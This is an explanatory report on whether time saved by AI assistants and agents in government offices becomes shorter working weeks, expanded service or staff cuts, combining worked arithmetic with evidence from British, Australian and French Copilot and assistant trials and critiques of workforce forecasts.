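# Whether AI productivity gains in government become shorter hours, more service or fewer staff

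## What can a government do with the time AI saves?

Much of a government's work is office work, such as reading applications, drafting letters, deciding cases and keeping records. Generative AI assistants like Microsoft 365 Copilot draft, summarise and search for an employee who stays in charge of the task. AI agents, by contrast, handle a whole case with little step-by-step direction. When either kind of tool lets staff do the same work in less time without lowering its quality, output per hour worked rises, which is a productivity gain.

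A public body with hours to spare can use them in three main ways. It can shorten the working week without cutting pay. It can keep staff and hours as they are and handle more cases, clear a backlog or take more care over each decision. Or it can employ fewer people. In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would remove 25,000 civil service posts, roughly 15% of the total, in an overhaul led by AI. The French government is rolling out an AI assistant to all public sector workers but says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). A US bill described in Sataua's *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (2026) would turn AI gains into a 32-hour week with no loss of weekly pay.

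The gain can also go to staff as higher pay. If nobody decides how to use the saved time, it becomes absorbed time, which goes into other work or slack.

### The arithmetic of a productivity gain

These uses compete with one another, and one line of arithmetic shows why:

output = output per hour × staff × hours per person

The equation holds by definition, because staff multiplied by hours per person gives total hours, and output per hour is output divided by total hours. So when output per hour rises, output must rise, or staff or hours per person must fall. For small changes the percentages roughly add, so if output per hour rises 6%, the percentage rise in output plus the percentage cuts in staff and hours per person will total about 6%.

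A hypothetical office of 1,000 people on a 37-hour week decides 18,500 benefit claims a week, at two hours a claim. An AI assistant cuts the time per claim by 6%, to 1.88 hours. This is a realistic saving, since British civil servants in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour day. The same claims then take 34,780 hours instead of 37,000, which frees 2,220 hours a week.

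| Use of the saving | Staff | Hours a week | Claims a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 37 | 18,500 |
| Shorter hours | 1,000 | 34.8 | 18,500 |
| Fewer staff | 940 | 37 | 18,500 |
| Service expansion | 1,000 | 37 | 19,681 |
| A mix | 980 | 36 | 18,766 |

Shorter hours here would give staff three free days every ten weeks. Expanding the service yields 6.4% more claims, slightly above the 6% saving, because each hour now produces 1 ÷ 0.94 times as many claims as before. The last row shows one of many possible mixes: 20 fewer posts, an hour off for everyone and 1.4% more claims.

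The gap between the percentage of time saved and the percentage gain in hourly output widens quickly as the saving grows, which matters for a four-day week. This usually means 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay, in the words of *Mythbuster* (2024), a leaflet from Britain's largest civil service union, the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS). To keep output unchanged, staff must do the same work in 20% less time, so output per hour must rise by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A single AI time saving of 6% is well short of the 20% needed. It would take between three and four such savings, each applied to the hours left after the last, to free a whole day a week.

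The productivity gain needed for a 32-hour week also depends on current hours. Going from 40 hours to 32 is a 20% cut, but an office already on 37 hours needs a cut of only 13.5%, which takes 15.6% more output per hour to maintain output. Compressed hours, where staff fit full-time hours into fewer days, need no gain because hours per person do not change.

Whole economies have faced the same choice for a century. Jericho (2026), in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, recalls John Maynard Keynes's 1930 suggestion that people might one day need to work only about 15 hours a week. Working hours did fall from the 44-hour standard week of that time, but people's wants grew along with productivity, and they kept working to pay for them. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, objects to forecasts of mass job loss because countries can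 respond to even a huge surge in productivity by shortening the working week and the working year. This is possible under the identity, but whether hours fall depends on who has the power to change them.

### What the software takes back

The table leaves out the cost of the AI tool. In *Copilot*, a set of slides from an Australian consultancy, Sweeney (2026) puts the licence at AU$26.91 per user a month and adds that training, change management and data clean-up typically double the cost. For 1,000 users, the total is about AU$646,000 a year. If a post costs AU$130,000 a year with pension and overheads, the tool costs about as much as five posts.

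If the office has to pay for the software from its own budget, every row of the table changes a little. An office that wants shorter hours must leave five posts unfilled, and the other 995 people work 34.95 hours, about ten minutes a week more than they would without that expense. Service expansion brings 5.9% more claims instead of 6.4%. Cutting to 940 people saves the pay of 55 posts instead of 60. The software takes up a larger share of the gain if the time saving turns out smaller. Sweeney reports that Microsoft promises about 1.2 hours a week per user, which in this office equals about 32 posts, and the software would then use up nearly a sixth of the gain.

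Under HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), the finance ministry's guide to counting efficiencies, British departments are supposed to subtract the costs of delivery, including the running costs of a new system, before they report a saving. But Parker (2026), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, found in *Measuring up* that productivity studies rarely count the lifetime costs of the technology. Productivity can also rise by one measure and not by another. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, gives the example of a hospital that buys more medical equipment. Its staff may get more done per hour while the hospital as a whole, equipment included, becomes no more productive.

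### Higher pay and absorbed time

The identity does not include pay. To raise pay, an office must first use the saved time to bring in money or cut spending. If the example office shrinks to 940 people and keeps its old pay budget, the remaining staff could earn about 6.4% more before software costs. A firm can also sell the extra output and pay staff from the proceeds. Even in the wider economy, pay can lag productivity. Jericho puts the rise in Australian productivity since 1991 at 56%, compared with 42% for real hourly earnings.

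In the British civil service, central rules further limit how departments can turn productivity gains into higher pay or more leave. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) caps the increase in a department's total pay costs at 3.5%, including the cost of any extra annual leave. A department that wants to exceed the cap in return for higher productivity has to make an exceptional case, with savings that cover the cost in the medium term.

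Staff would like several of these things at once. Kaye (2026), in *The Re:View 16 October 2026*, lists the demands on which PCS was preparing to ballot its roughly 170,000 civil service members, including a 10% pay rise, progress towards a four-day week and an end to job-cut programmes. By the identity, a complete move to four days with headcount fixed would use up a 25% rise in output per hour, leaving nothing for better service. The pay rise would need new money.

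Absorbed time is harder to place in the identity, because the answer depends on which hours one counts. Suh and Oh (2026), two Bank of Korea economists, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They asked how many hours people actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and separately how much they produced compared with a level of 100 before AI. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported 3.8% less working time, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job.

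These people work fewer hours than before, but their contracted hours haven't changed. Their employer sees the same staff, the same week and the same output, and so no productivity gain. The survey covers all kinds of employers, and people estimated both their time and their output themselves. Errors in such estimates pull a correlation towards zero, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. Still, the survey shows how workers can save time without their finance department seeing it.

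### How a public body differs from a firm

A firm that needs 6% less labour can cut its prices, win customers and sell more. Its managers learn from the sales whether anyone wanted the extra output. A benefits office can't learn this from sales, because claimants pay nothing. Deciding 1,181 more claims a week brings in no revenue, and the number of claims depends on the law and on people's circumstances. Once the office has cleared its backlog, there may be no further claims to decide, and it can then expand its service only by making better or quicker decisions.

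Even where there is plenty of unmet need, more service can mean different things. Parker describes research with social workers who used AI transcription to cut their paperwork. The social workers hoped to spend the time on their relationships with the people in their care, but some managers implied they might raise caseloads instead. Both count as service expansion, but Parker warns that heavier caseloads could bring more stress, more resignations and less careful practice, which would reduce the gain.

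Demand can also grow without any decision by government. In a study reported by The Straits Times, Chris Schmitz of Berlin's Hertie School and co-authors documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people file with the help of AI. A surge that raised the example office's workload by 6.4% would use up the whole gain. The office's output would rise, which would look like an expansion of service, but nobody would get a decision sooner.

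Some public bodies charge fees, and they can also use the gain to lower them. HM Treasury gives the example of an organisation that saves £10 million through automation and cuts its fees by the same amount, so the saving goes to the people who use the service.

Governments also differ from firms in what happens to the money they save. A firm's owners keep it, but a public body works within a budget that a legislature votes, and what it does not spend may go to other priorities or back to the treasury. American agencies decide how many staff they need, but only within the funds that Congress appropriates, according to *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Managers usually don't control hours either, because a law or a collective agreement fixes them. At Britain's Forestry Commission, a shorter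 week on full pay had featured in pay negotiations for two years, according to Civil Service World's *Forestry Commission staff back shorter working week*. Different people therefore control different terms of the identity. The manager who brings in the AI tool can influence output per hour, but needs the consent of others to shorten the week and may not be allowed to keep the money saved by leaving a post empty.

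### From spare minutes to empty posts

Budget officials distinguish between cashable and non-cashable savings. A cashable saving is money that a government can take out of a budget, such as the salary of a post it no longer fills. A non-cashable saving frees time without reducing spending. HM Treasury calls the two "cash releasing" and "non-cash releasing", and its examples show that the distinction depends little on the technology. In the non-cashable example, a new IT system lets ten staff answer 150 queries an hour instead of 100, on the same budget. In the cashable example, a call centre automates the logging and sorting of queries and handles its daily target of 5,000 with half the staff, which would allow it to cut its budget. HM Treasury describes the distinction as "one of choice", between a smaller budget for the same output and more output for the same budget. A shorter week on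 full pay, with output unchanged, fits neither description.

The example office's saving is non-cashable at first, whatever the government intends. Each of the 1,000 staff saves about two hours and thirteen minutes a week, a few minutes at a time, so nobody's job has become unnecessary. To turn the saving into 60 empty posts, managers have to regroup the work so that 940 people have full weeks and 60 have none. Until then, the 60 posts are only a full-time equivalent figure.

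A full-time equivalent, or FTE, counts staff in units of full-time jobs, so two half-time employees make one. OMB calculates it by dividing the regular hours employees work in a year, including paid leave, by the hours in a full-time year, such as 2,080 (52 weeks of 40 hours). In the example, 2,220 free hours divided by a 37-hour week make 60 FTE. The unit is useful for budgets but misleading about people, because it adds up parts of many jobs as if they were whole ones. It also fits poorly with shorter hours. Under OMB's formula, an American employee who moved from 40 hours to 32 on full salary would count as 0.8 FTE, or as 1 FTE if the agency recorded the free day as paid leave.

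Once the office no longer needs the posts, it still has to cut them. It can pay people to leave, or it can rely on attrition, which means not replacing those who retire or resign. If 8% of the example office's staff leave each year, 60 posts fall vacant in nine months; at 4% it takes a year and a half. Attrition requires no severance pay, whereas paying people to leave saves less than one might expect. Based on earlier schemes, the IFS estimated that the £150 million the British government set aside for exit schemes in 2025 might save about £100 million a year. That is less than 1% of the civil service's administrative pay bill, and the IFS expects that departments will need other measures, such as reduced hiring, to meet their savings targets.

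When a government cuts staff by not replacing people who leave, the cuts don't necessarily fall where AI has saved time. A team with no use for AI may lose three people while the team that gained most from it loses nobody. Unless managers can move staff between the two, service gets worse in places that were already stretched.

### Why public output is hard to measure

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether output has stayed the same. Statisticians can add up a firm's very different products by valuing them at the prices customers pay. Most public services are free at the point of use, so they have no such prices. The IFS asks how one should value a hip replacement against an MRI scan, or an arrest for assault against a police patrol that may or may not deter a crime.

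Statisticians usually use costs in place of prices. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts the activities of services such as benefits administration and weights each activity by its cost, so an extra expensive treatment adds more to output than an extra cheap one. The example office's 1,181 extra claims would therefore count as more output, but extra care over the old 18,500 claims would not unless the statisticians also adjusted for quality, which the ONS has only begun to do for benefits. This gives an office that wants its gain to appear in the figures a reason to prefer more cases to better decisions.

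The ONS does not count activities for about a third of public service output. In defence, immigration and several other services, it assumes that output equals inputs such as staff, purchases and buildings, so measured productivity stays constant. If the example office handled immigration cases and shrank to 940 people while deciding as many cases as before, its recorded output would fall with the staff. Buying more software would raise its recorded output, whether or not the software helped anyone.

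The same ONS figures show that productivity across all British public services rose by 0.3% in the year to June 2026. A 6% saving in staff time across all of them would be a much larger gain, even after allowing for buildings and purchases, but the official figures could not measure it in those immigration and defence offices.

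## How much time has AI saved in government offices?

A 6% saving in staff time would barely show up in national statistics, so the evidence comes from trials inside agencies. Nearly all of these trials tested assistants that help with drafting, searching and summarising, and most measured the saving by asking users how much time they had saved.

The figure of 26 minutes a day comes from the largest trial. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 20,000 employees of 12 British public bodies, including the tax authority and the Home Office, had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Towards the end, the Government Digital Service surveyed them about how much time it saved. Few people know how many minutes a tool saves them, so respondents chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top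 one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving.

Capping the top band at an hour makes that average a little too low, but the mix of people who answered probably makes it too high. Of the 20,000, 7,115 replied, and only 2% of those had never used Copilot, whereas usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had been inactive over the previous 30 days. If that fifth saved nothing, the average across all licences drops to about 21 minutes. In the extreme case, where none of the non-respondents saved any time, it drops to 9 minutes.

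The trial had no control group of similar staff doing the same work without the tool, and nobody timed the work before the trial began. A minister told the UK Parliament (2025) that the methodology was "robust", but the Government Digital Service advises readers to weigh self-reported savings against other research.

An AI tool's popularity is a poor guide to how much time it saves. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that 86% of participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial wanted to keep the tool, but only one in three used it every day. Staff who use a tool only a few times a week can like it and still save very little time.

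### Diaries, comparison groups and timed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade (2025), in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, tried to measure the time saved more accurately. It had 1,000 Copilot licences in the last three months of 2024 and asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November. They recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries.

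Its analysts then counted time as a loss if people had thrown away what Copilot produced or had done the task only because they had Copilot, which a simple survey would miss. With this correction, the average saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for a piece of data analysis and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing 0.5.

Multiplying the average time saved on each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a weekly saving of more than four and a half hours per diary keeper before the corrections and about two hours after them. The corrected figure is 5.5% of a 37-hour week, very close to the result of the cross-government survey. Both results are weakened by their reliance on users' guesses about how long the work would have taken without the tool. In addition, volunteers who had asked for a licence filled in 82%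 of the diaries.

To check the guesses, the department watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others, and did it better. They wrote emails 13 seconds faster. In Excel, they were four and a half minutes slower and less accurate. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others, so the time saved on slides was not a productivity gain. With so few people, one unusually skilled or clumsy participant could have skewed any of these results.

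The department also interviewed colleagues without licences, who had noticed no rise in productivity among licence holders. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had not set out to test this and had collected little data on it.

The only large comparison of AI users and non-users comes from the Department for Work and Pensions (2026), which runs Britain's benefits system. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* studied 3,549 head-office staff who had licences between October 2024 and March 2025. It did not include staff in Jobcentres, where claimants are seen. The analysts asked 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. They then used regression to compare people of similar grade, age, job type and so on. Their main estimate was that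 users spent 19 minutes less a day on these tasks.

That number is the average of eight estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. They add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day and far more than most users claimed. When the department asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said between half an hour and an hour, and the rest said less or nothing. Those answers come to an average of about 37 minutes under the Government Digital Service's method for averaging bands. The two groups probably differed in their work, or in how they filled in the form, in ways the regression could not account for.

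The result also depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI, which raised the estimated saving from 10 to 12 minutes to 19. The analysts say people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway, so a raw comparison hides part of the effect. However, they asked about this interest only after people had used the tool, and the department accepts that the experience may have influenced the answers. If it did, the lower figure may be more accurate.

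The French government tested its own AI assistant with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, and its public transformation directorate (DITP) evaluated the trial with academic researchers. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports timings for only 33 staff, from the finance and justice ministries, who each did two tasks, one with the assistant and one without. Replying to a chain of emails took 21 minutes without it and 19 with it, a saving of 12%. Summarising a six-page document took 33 minutes without it and 28 with it, a saving of 16%. Two independent markers scored the texts written with the assistant about one point higher out of 20.

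The participants were volunteers in an artificial setting, and DITP warns against applying the result to the whole civil service. The respondents to its questionnaires were also an unusual group, with 86% in the top category of civil servants. Two-thirds of testers said the assistant saved them time. Of those, 4% reported saving several hours a day, and the rest were split almost evenly between several hours a week and less than an hour a week. One manager thought it saved no time overall, because managers still have to approve everything. In the same month, the government extended the assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026).

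| Trial | Tool | Evidence | Comparison | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Copilot, late 2024 | 7,115 users' own estimates | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Copilot, late 2024 | 300 diaries with users' own estimates, plus 11 people observed | Five non-users, in the observed tasks only | About two hours a week |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Copilot, 2024–25 | 1,716 users' own reports of time spent | 2,535 non-users, not chosen at random | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
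| DITP | French state assistant, 2026 | 33 people, timed | Each task done with and without the tool | 12% on emails, 16% on summaries |

The British results all come from the Copilot of about two years ago, and models have improved greatly since then. The French assistant is newer, but 57% of its testers said other generative AI tools met their needs better, so it is not the best software available either.

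### How far 26 minutes goes towards a free day

Copilot's reported saving of 26 minutes a day is about 6% of a British civil servant's working day. A four-day week with unchanged output would require saving 20%, or 89 minutes a day, so the reported saving is a little under a third of what is needed. The Government Digital Service puts Copilot's saving at 13 working days a year, whereas a four-day week would free about 45.

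Some agencies report much larger savings on particular tasks. The French prime minister's office asked three state inspectorates to work out what productivity gains AI could bring. Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) conducted more than 120 interviews and collected dozens of examples in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*. The government's procurement department expects buyers to spend over 60% less time finding suppliers. Lawyers in the economic and financial ministries do their documentary research in half the time. Foreign ministry staff save three hours of typing for each hour of recording.

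How much of the working week AI saves depends on how much of the week the task takes up. A lawyer who spends a fifth of the week on research and does it in half the time saves 10% of the week. Freeing a whole day would require halving the time spent on 40% of the job. At the speeds in the French timed test, even someone who did nothing but summarise documents would save only 16% of the week, which is less than a day.

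Some figures measure response time rather than staff time. An AI tool that suggests replies to comments from the public cut the average response time from 19 days to three. That is a real improvement for the people who wrote in, but much of the 19 days was presumably waiting, so the figure is almost no guide to how many hours civil servants saved.

A few examples come near the 20% mark. At a centre in Haute-Savoie that checks 30,000 to 40,000 staffing decisions a year for local authorities, an AI tool that analyses the documents in advance freed 20% of the team's time. This was a single team using a tool made for one repetitive task. Among regional health agency staff who had used AI for more than nine months, nearly a quarter reported saving up to five hours a week, or about 14% of a 35-hour week. Experienced users might save more because they have learned to use the tool well, or the people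 who kept using it may be those for whom it worked. Cunéo and colleagues conclude that AI in French public bodies mostly produces scattered time savings that the administrations themselves rarely measure.

### What changes when software finishes the whole task

An AI assistant shortens some of the steps in a task, saving staff a few minutes at a time. An AI agent does all the steps, leaving staff to check the result and handle the cases it cannot.

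The benefits office described earlier, with 1,000 staff and 18,500 claims a week, illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI agent completes three in ten claims, and an official spends 15 minutes checking each of those instead of two hours deciding it. The average staff time per claim would fall from 120 minutes to 88.5, a saving of 26%, which is more than a four-day week requires.

The saving depends on how long each check takes and which claims the agent can handle. It is 20% if a check takes 40 minutes and 15% if it takes an hour. Agents will probably do the simple claims first, and if those took staff only an hour each, the saving would be 11% even with 15-minute checks. The remaining claims would be harder on average, so staff might get through fewer a day than before and look less productive.

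Managers cannot always shorten the checks on AI output. The European Union's AI Act classes many of the systems that public bodies are likely to use, including those that affect access to benefits, as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Estonia and South Korea are starting to use agents for administrative work, but under human supervision. In the British trial of 2024, staff who tried Copilot's agents struggled to identify which documents the agents' answers had come from. An official who cannot trace an answer to its source has to redo much of the work to check it.

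Tools that complete a whole step of a job already save much more time than assistants do. A British tool called Extract turns old planning documents into digital data in three minutes, which used to take one or two hours. Boston Consulting Group estimates, as Cunéo and colleagues report, that automating tasks one by one saves 34–45% of the time in customer support, and that redesigning the whole process around AI would raise this to 48–66%. For legal work, the estimates are 21–31% and 26–38%. These are a consultancy's projections, so they are better evidence of the relative value of redesign than of what an agency will achieve.

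AI agents would also make the time saved easier to measure. Office records would show which cases an agent had closed, so staff wouldn't have to estimate the minutes they saved. Managers could also combine the time saved on whole cases into free days or vacant posts far more easily than they could scattered minutes.

Suppliers also price agents differently from assistants. An office pays a fixed price for a Copilot licence, but often pays for agents by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. An agent that works through a whole case uses many more tokens than an assistant that drafts one letter, so the cost of saving time with agents grows with the number of cases. By October 2026, the French government was considering limits on employees' AI use because token-based pricing was inflating its bills, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses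 des agents de l'État* (2026).

### Forecasts for the whole public sector

Forecasts of the time AI could save are much higher than the trial results. In *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, estimates that AI could save a fifth of all public sector working time. It thinks software and AI-enabled equipment could partly automate more than 40% of public employees' tasks. Together, these figures imply that AI would roughly halve the time spent on those tasks.

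They started with O*NET, an American database of about 20,000 tasks from different occupations. To rate whether AI could help with each task, they used GPT-4 rather than experts. GPT-4, made by OpenAI, was then one of the strongest models. They then applied the ratings to the jobs people hold in Britain, as recorded in the Labour Force Survey.

*Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimates that generative AI could support about 41% of public sector working time. The estimate draws on a time-use survey from the Office for National Statistics. Werner (2025) notes in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* that the potential is greatest in administrative and routine tasks.

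The time AI could "support" is the part of the working day in which it could be of some use, not the time it would save. The saving depends on how much faster the work becomes. In a widely used method for rating tasks, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed to AI if the technology could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. The method does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

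The gap between the forecasts and the trials may well come from how much faster AI makes the work, rather than how much of the work it can reach. If AI halved the time for 41% of public sector work, it would save about 20% of all working time, which is the Tony Blair Institute's figure. If it cut the time for that work by 12% to 16%, as in the French timed test, it would save 5% to 7% of all working time, which is about what British civil servants reported.

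The gain would also be uneven. Cunéo and colleagues applied ratings from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, to French public jobs. One public employee in five has a job exposed to AI, and 13% have significantly exposed jobs, mostly in offices. Some 47%, including teachers, police officers and care assistants, do work that is mostly not exposed. Cunéo's team stresses that exposure does not predict productivity, and that AI might still help a teacher mark essays. But if only the exposed fifth of employees saved a fifth of their time, the total saving across the public workforce would be 4%. Payroll clerks who saved that much of their time could work a four-day week, while a primary school could save almost nothing.

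The same estimate can support opposite policies. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government could use the savings to hire more frontline staff, and savings worth 1% of GDP would pay for about a third more people in the health service. Or it could shrink the public workforce by a sixth, around a million people. A saving of one-fifth would also be exactly enough to give every public employee a four-day week. The institute does not propose this, but it assumes shorter hours for some workers. It sets aside 2.3 million in professions with staff shortages, such as nursing and teaching, and expects them to use some of the time to work less unpaid overtime.

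That exclusion makes the job-cutting version more drastic than it looks. The British public sector has nearly six million employees, so excluding 2.3 million leaves about 3.7 million. Cutting a million posts from that group would eliminate about 27% of its jobs. Staff in these occupations would have to save more than four times the share of their time that Copilot users reported saving.

### Objections to the forecasts

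Critics of the Tony Blair Institute's paper focused on its use of GPT-4 to judge what AI could do. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) reports that experts who spoke to the news site 404 Media found this circular, and that one compared it to writing down the answers of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The researcher Dallas Card points out in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that the paper dismisses earlier work by OpenAI, which combined GPT-4's ratings with those of human annotators, on the grounds that such models are "mysterious" and "not deterministic". The institute then essentially handed the whole question to GPT-4.

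Card quotes the institute's defence that asking experts to judge every task would have made the analysis "intractable". The International Labour Organization had the same problem with 30,000 tasks and also used AI to rate them, and the French inspectorates considered those ratings good enough to work with. Mistakes on individual tasks matter less across 20,000 tasks, provided that some overrate AI and others underrate it. But if the model consistently overrates what AI can do, adding more tasks doesn't help, and only a comparison with measured savings would reveal the error.

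The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about uncounted lifetime costs applies less to this forecast than to the trials. The Tony Blair Institute subtracts about £4 billion a year in long-run costs from a saving of £41 billion, leaving £37 billion. Its costs may still be too low, since Cunéo and colleagues found that actual spending on AI usually exceeds the forecast, but even if they were three times as high, the saving would be £29 billion. An error in the estimate of time saved would matter more. If AI freed 6% of staff time instead of a sixth, the gross saving would be about £15 billion.

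Defenders of the larger figures can also argue that 26 minutes a day is a starting point, because the trials tested a more limited use of AI. The British trials gave people a general assistant for a few months and left their jobs as they were, while the Tony Blair Institute describes AI used "to its fullest possible extent", with new data systems and trained staff, over about ten years. Companies that Cunéo and colleagues studied generally expect returns only after one to four years, once they have reorganised the work. The institute also based its estimate on what AI could do in 2024 and treated further progress as an additional scenario.

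This argument is reasonable, but a forecast that depends on full adoption is hard to disprove, and governments have heard similar ones before. In 2017, Deloitte's *How much time and money can AI save government* estimated that AI could free 30% of the American government workforce's time within five to seven years with enough investment, or 2% to 4% with minimal investment. That period has passed, and users of much more capable tools report savings closer to the lower estimate.

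A public body could settle much of the argument by giving out AI licences at random and then counting the finished work in its own records. The Department for Business and Trade gave around 300 of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff, but it measured the time saved with diaries, and only 54 of the 300 diaries came from those staff.

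## Where does saved time go when nobody decides?

Saved time may not show up in a count of finished work. In the benefits office of 1,000 people, an AI assistant that shortens a two-hour claim by 6% saves about seven minutes. An official needs roughly four days to save enough time for one more claim, and the minutes come a few at a time, between a phone call and a meeting. If nobody decides how to use them, they become absorbed time.

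Where saved minutes go depends on how the work arrives. An official who takes claims from a queue opens the next file seven minutes sooner, so the office decides more claims without anyone planning it. An official with a fixed list for the day may read a doubtful file twice, answer email or take a longer break. In the British cross-government trial of Copilot, the Government Digital Service found the largest savings, 24 minutes, in drafting documents. Copilot saved only nine minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings, but staff did them far more often.

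### How the minutes disappear

Managers notice some of the effects of AI tools, such as briefings arriving sooner, but they don't see which staff have time to spare. *Productivity*, a chapter of the Australian government's evaluation of its Copilot trial, reports that about 65% of managers thought the tool had improved their teams' quality and efficiency.

Staff have little reason to report the time they save with AI if they expect budget cuts and more work to follow. Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, for *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a Fabian Society report that the union supported. They argue that successful digital projects often lead to smaller departmental budgets and heavier workloads for staff.

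When an office has a backlog, saved time goes to it at once. Suppose the benefits office had 10,000 claims waiting and new ones kept arriving at the old rate. The 1,181 extra claims it could now decide each week would clear the backlog in about eight and a half weeks. Claimants would get their decisions sooner, and the office's spending would stay the same. Work without a formal queue has backlogs too. One interviewee at the Department for Work and Pensions would not have had time for important but non-urgent projects without Copilot.

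Some of the saved time goes to checking the AI's output. Some Australian participants read everything Copilot produced in search of errors, and up to 7%, depending on the task, said Copilot had made the work longer. The amount of checking varies widely by task. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, checking took less time than usual in 51% of the cases where people wrote an email with Copilot. For slides, it took longer than usual in 30% of cases.

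Otto and Donaghy describe "workslop", AI output that saves its author time but that somebody else has to correct later. One civil servant in their survey had gone back to a colleague about AI-generated content that the colleague had clearly not read in full. A user's estimate of 26 minutes saved a day probably leaves out the time other people spend checking and correcting the output.

Copilot also led people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When the Business and Trade analysts corrected for this, the average saving on editing a document fell from 1.6 hours to 0.4. The extra editing may have produced better documents, but it used up most of the apparent saving.

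### What staff say they did with the time

The most direct evidence comes from the Department for Work and Pensions, which asked its Copilot users how they had typically used the saved time in the past week and let them choose several answers. Of the 1,541 who replied, 89% said they had put it into other work tasks, and around 60% said they had used it to improve the quality of their work or to organise and plan.

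In the department's 19 interviews, users generally said their workload had not fallen. They had shifted time from routine administration to project delivery, planning and support for senior leaders. Some had taken on more responsibilities, and others had started taking breaks they used to skip. At the Department for Business and Trade, interviewees mentioned using the time for strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk.

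Over 70% of users in the cross-government trial agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent searching and doing mundane tasks, and increased the time they spent on strategic ones. In Australia, only 41% of 807 respondents said the tool let them spend more time on higher-value or more complex work. Some of them used that time for mentoring or meeting the people who use their services.

These answers suggest that staff spent most of the saved time on work, but they are weak evidence of what it achieved. Someone who ticked both "other tasks" and "quality" may have spent 25 minutes on one and a single minute on the other. Staff also judged for themselves which work was "strategic" or "higher value". A policy official may enjoy an extra hour of strategic thinking more than an hour of form-filling, whether or not the public benefits.

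### What studies of work in general find

Data on hours and pay are better for the wider workforce than for government. None of the studies below focuses on public employees, and one took place inside a private company.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large Danish surveys of AI use to administrative records of earnings and hours worked. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive. Yet two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as overseeing AI.

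Records like these cannot show when someone finishes early and stays at the desk. That may be why Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh reported a fall in active working time, while Danish records show no change. The Korean figure is an average, and individual results varied widely. About half of the users had saved almost no time, some had saved more than 20%, and a few were taking longer than before.

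Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. They offer three explanations. AI can make each hour of work more valuable, which gives people a reason to work more. It makes staff easier to monitor. It can also leave workers with worse alternatives, so they accept longer hours.

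The diaries record how people spent their time, which is better evidence than a guess at minutes saved. But the link is between hours and how exposed a person's occupation is to AI, and the person may not have used it. The data also end about a year after ChatGPT appeared. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) suggests another reason for caution. In occupations whose exposure to AI had risen, average hours increased by 12 minutes a week and hourly pay by about 2%, but these changes came from a different mix of workers and fewer part-time jobs, not from individual employees working longer or earning more. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also reports higher earnings in exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment.

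Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with 200 employees. According to Laura Counts, who described the study for the university, staff worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. One technology company can't represent all workplaces, but its employees behaved much like the British officials who took on extra projects.

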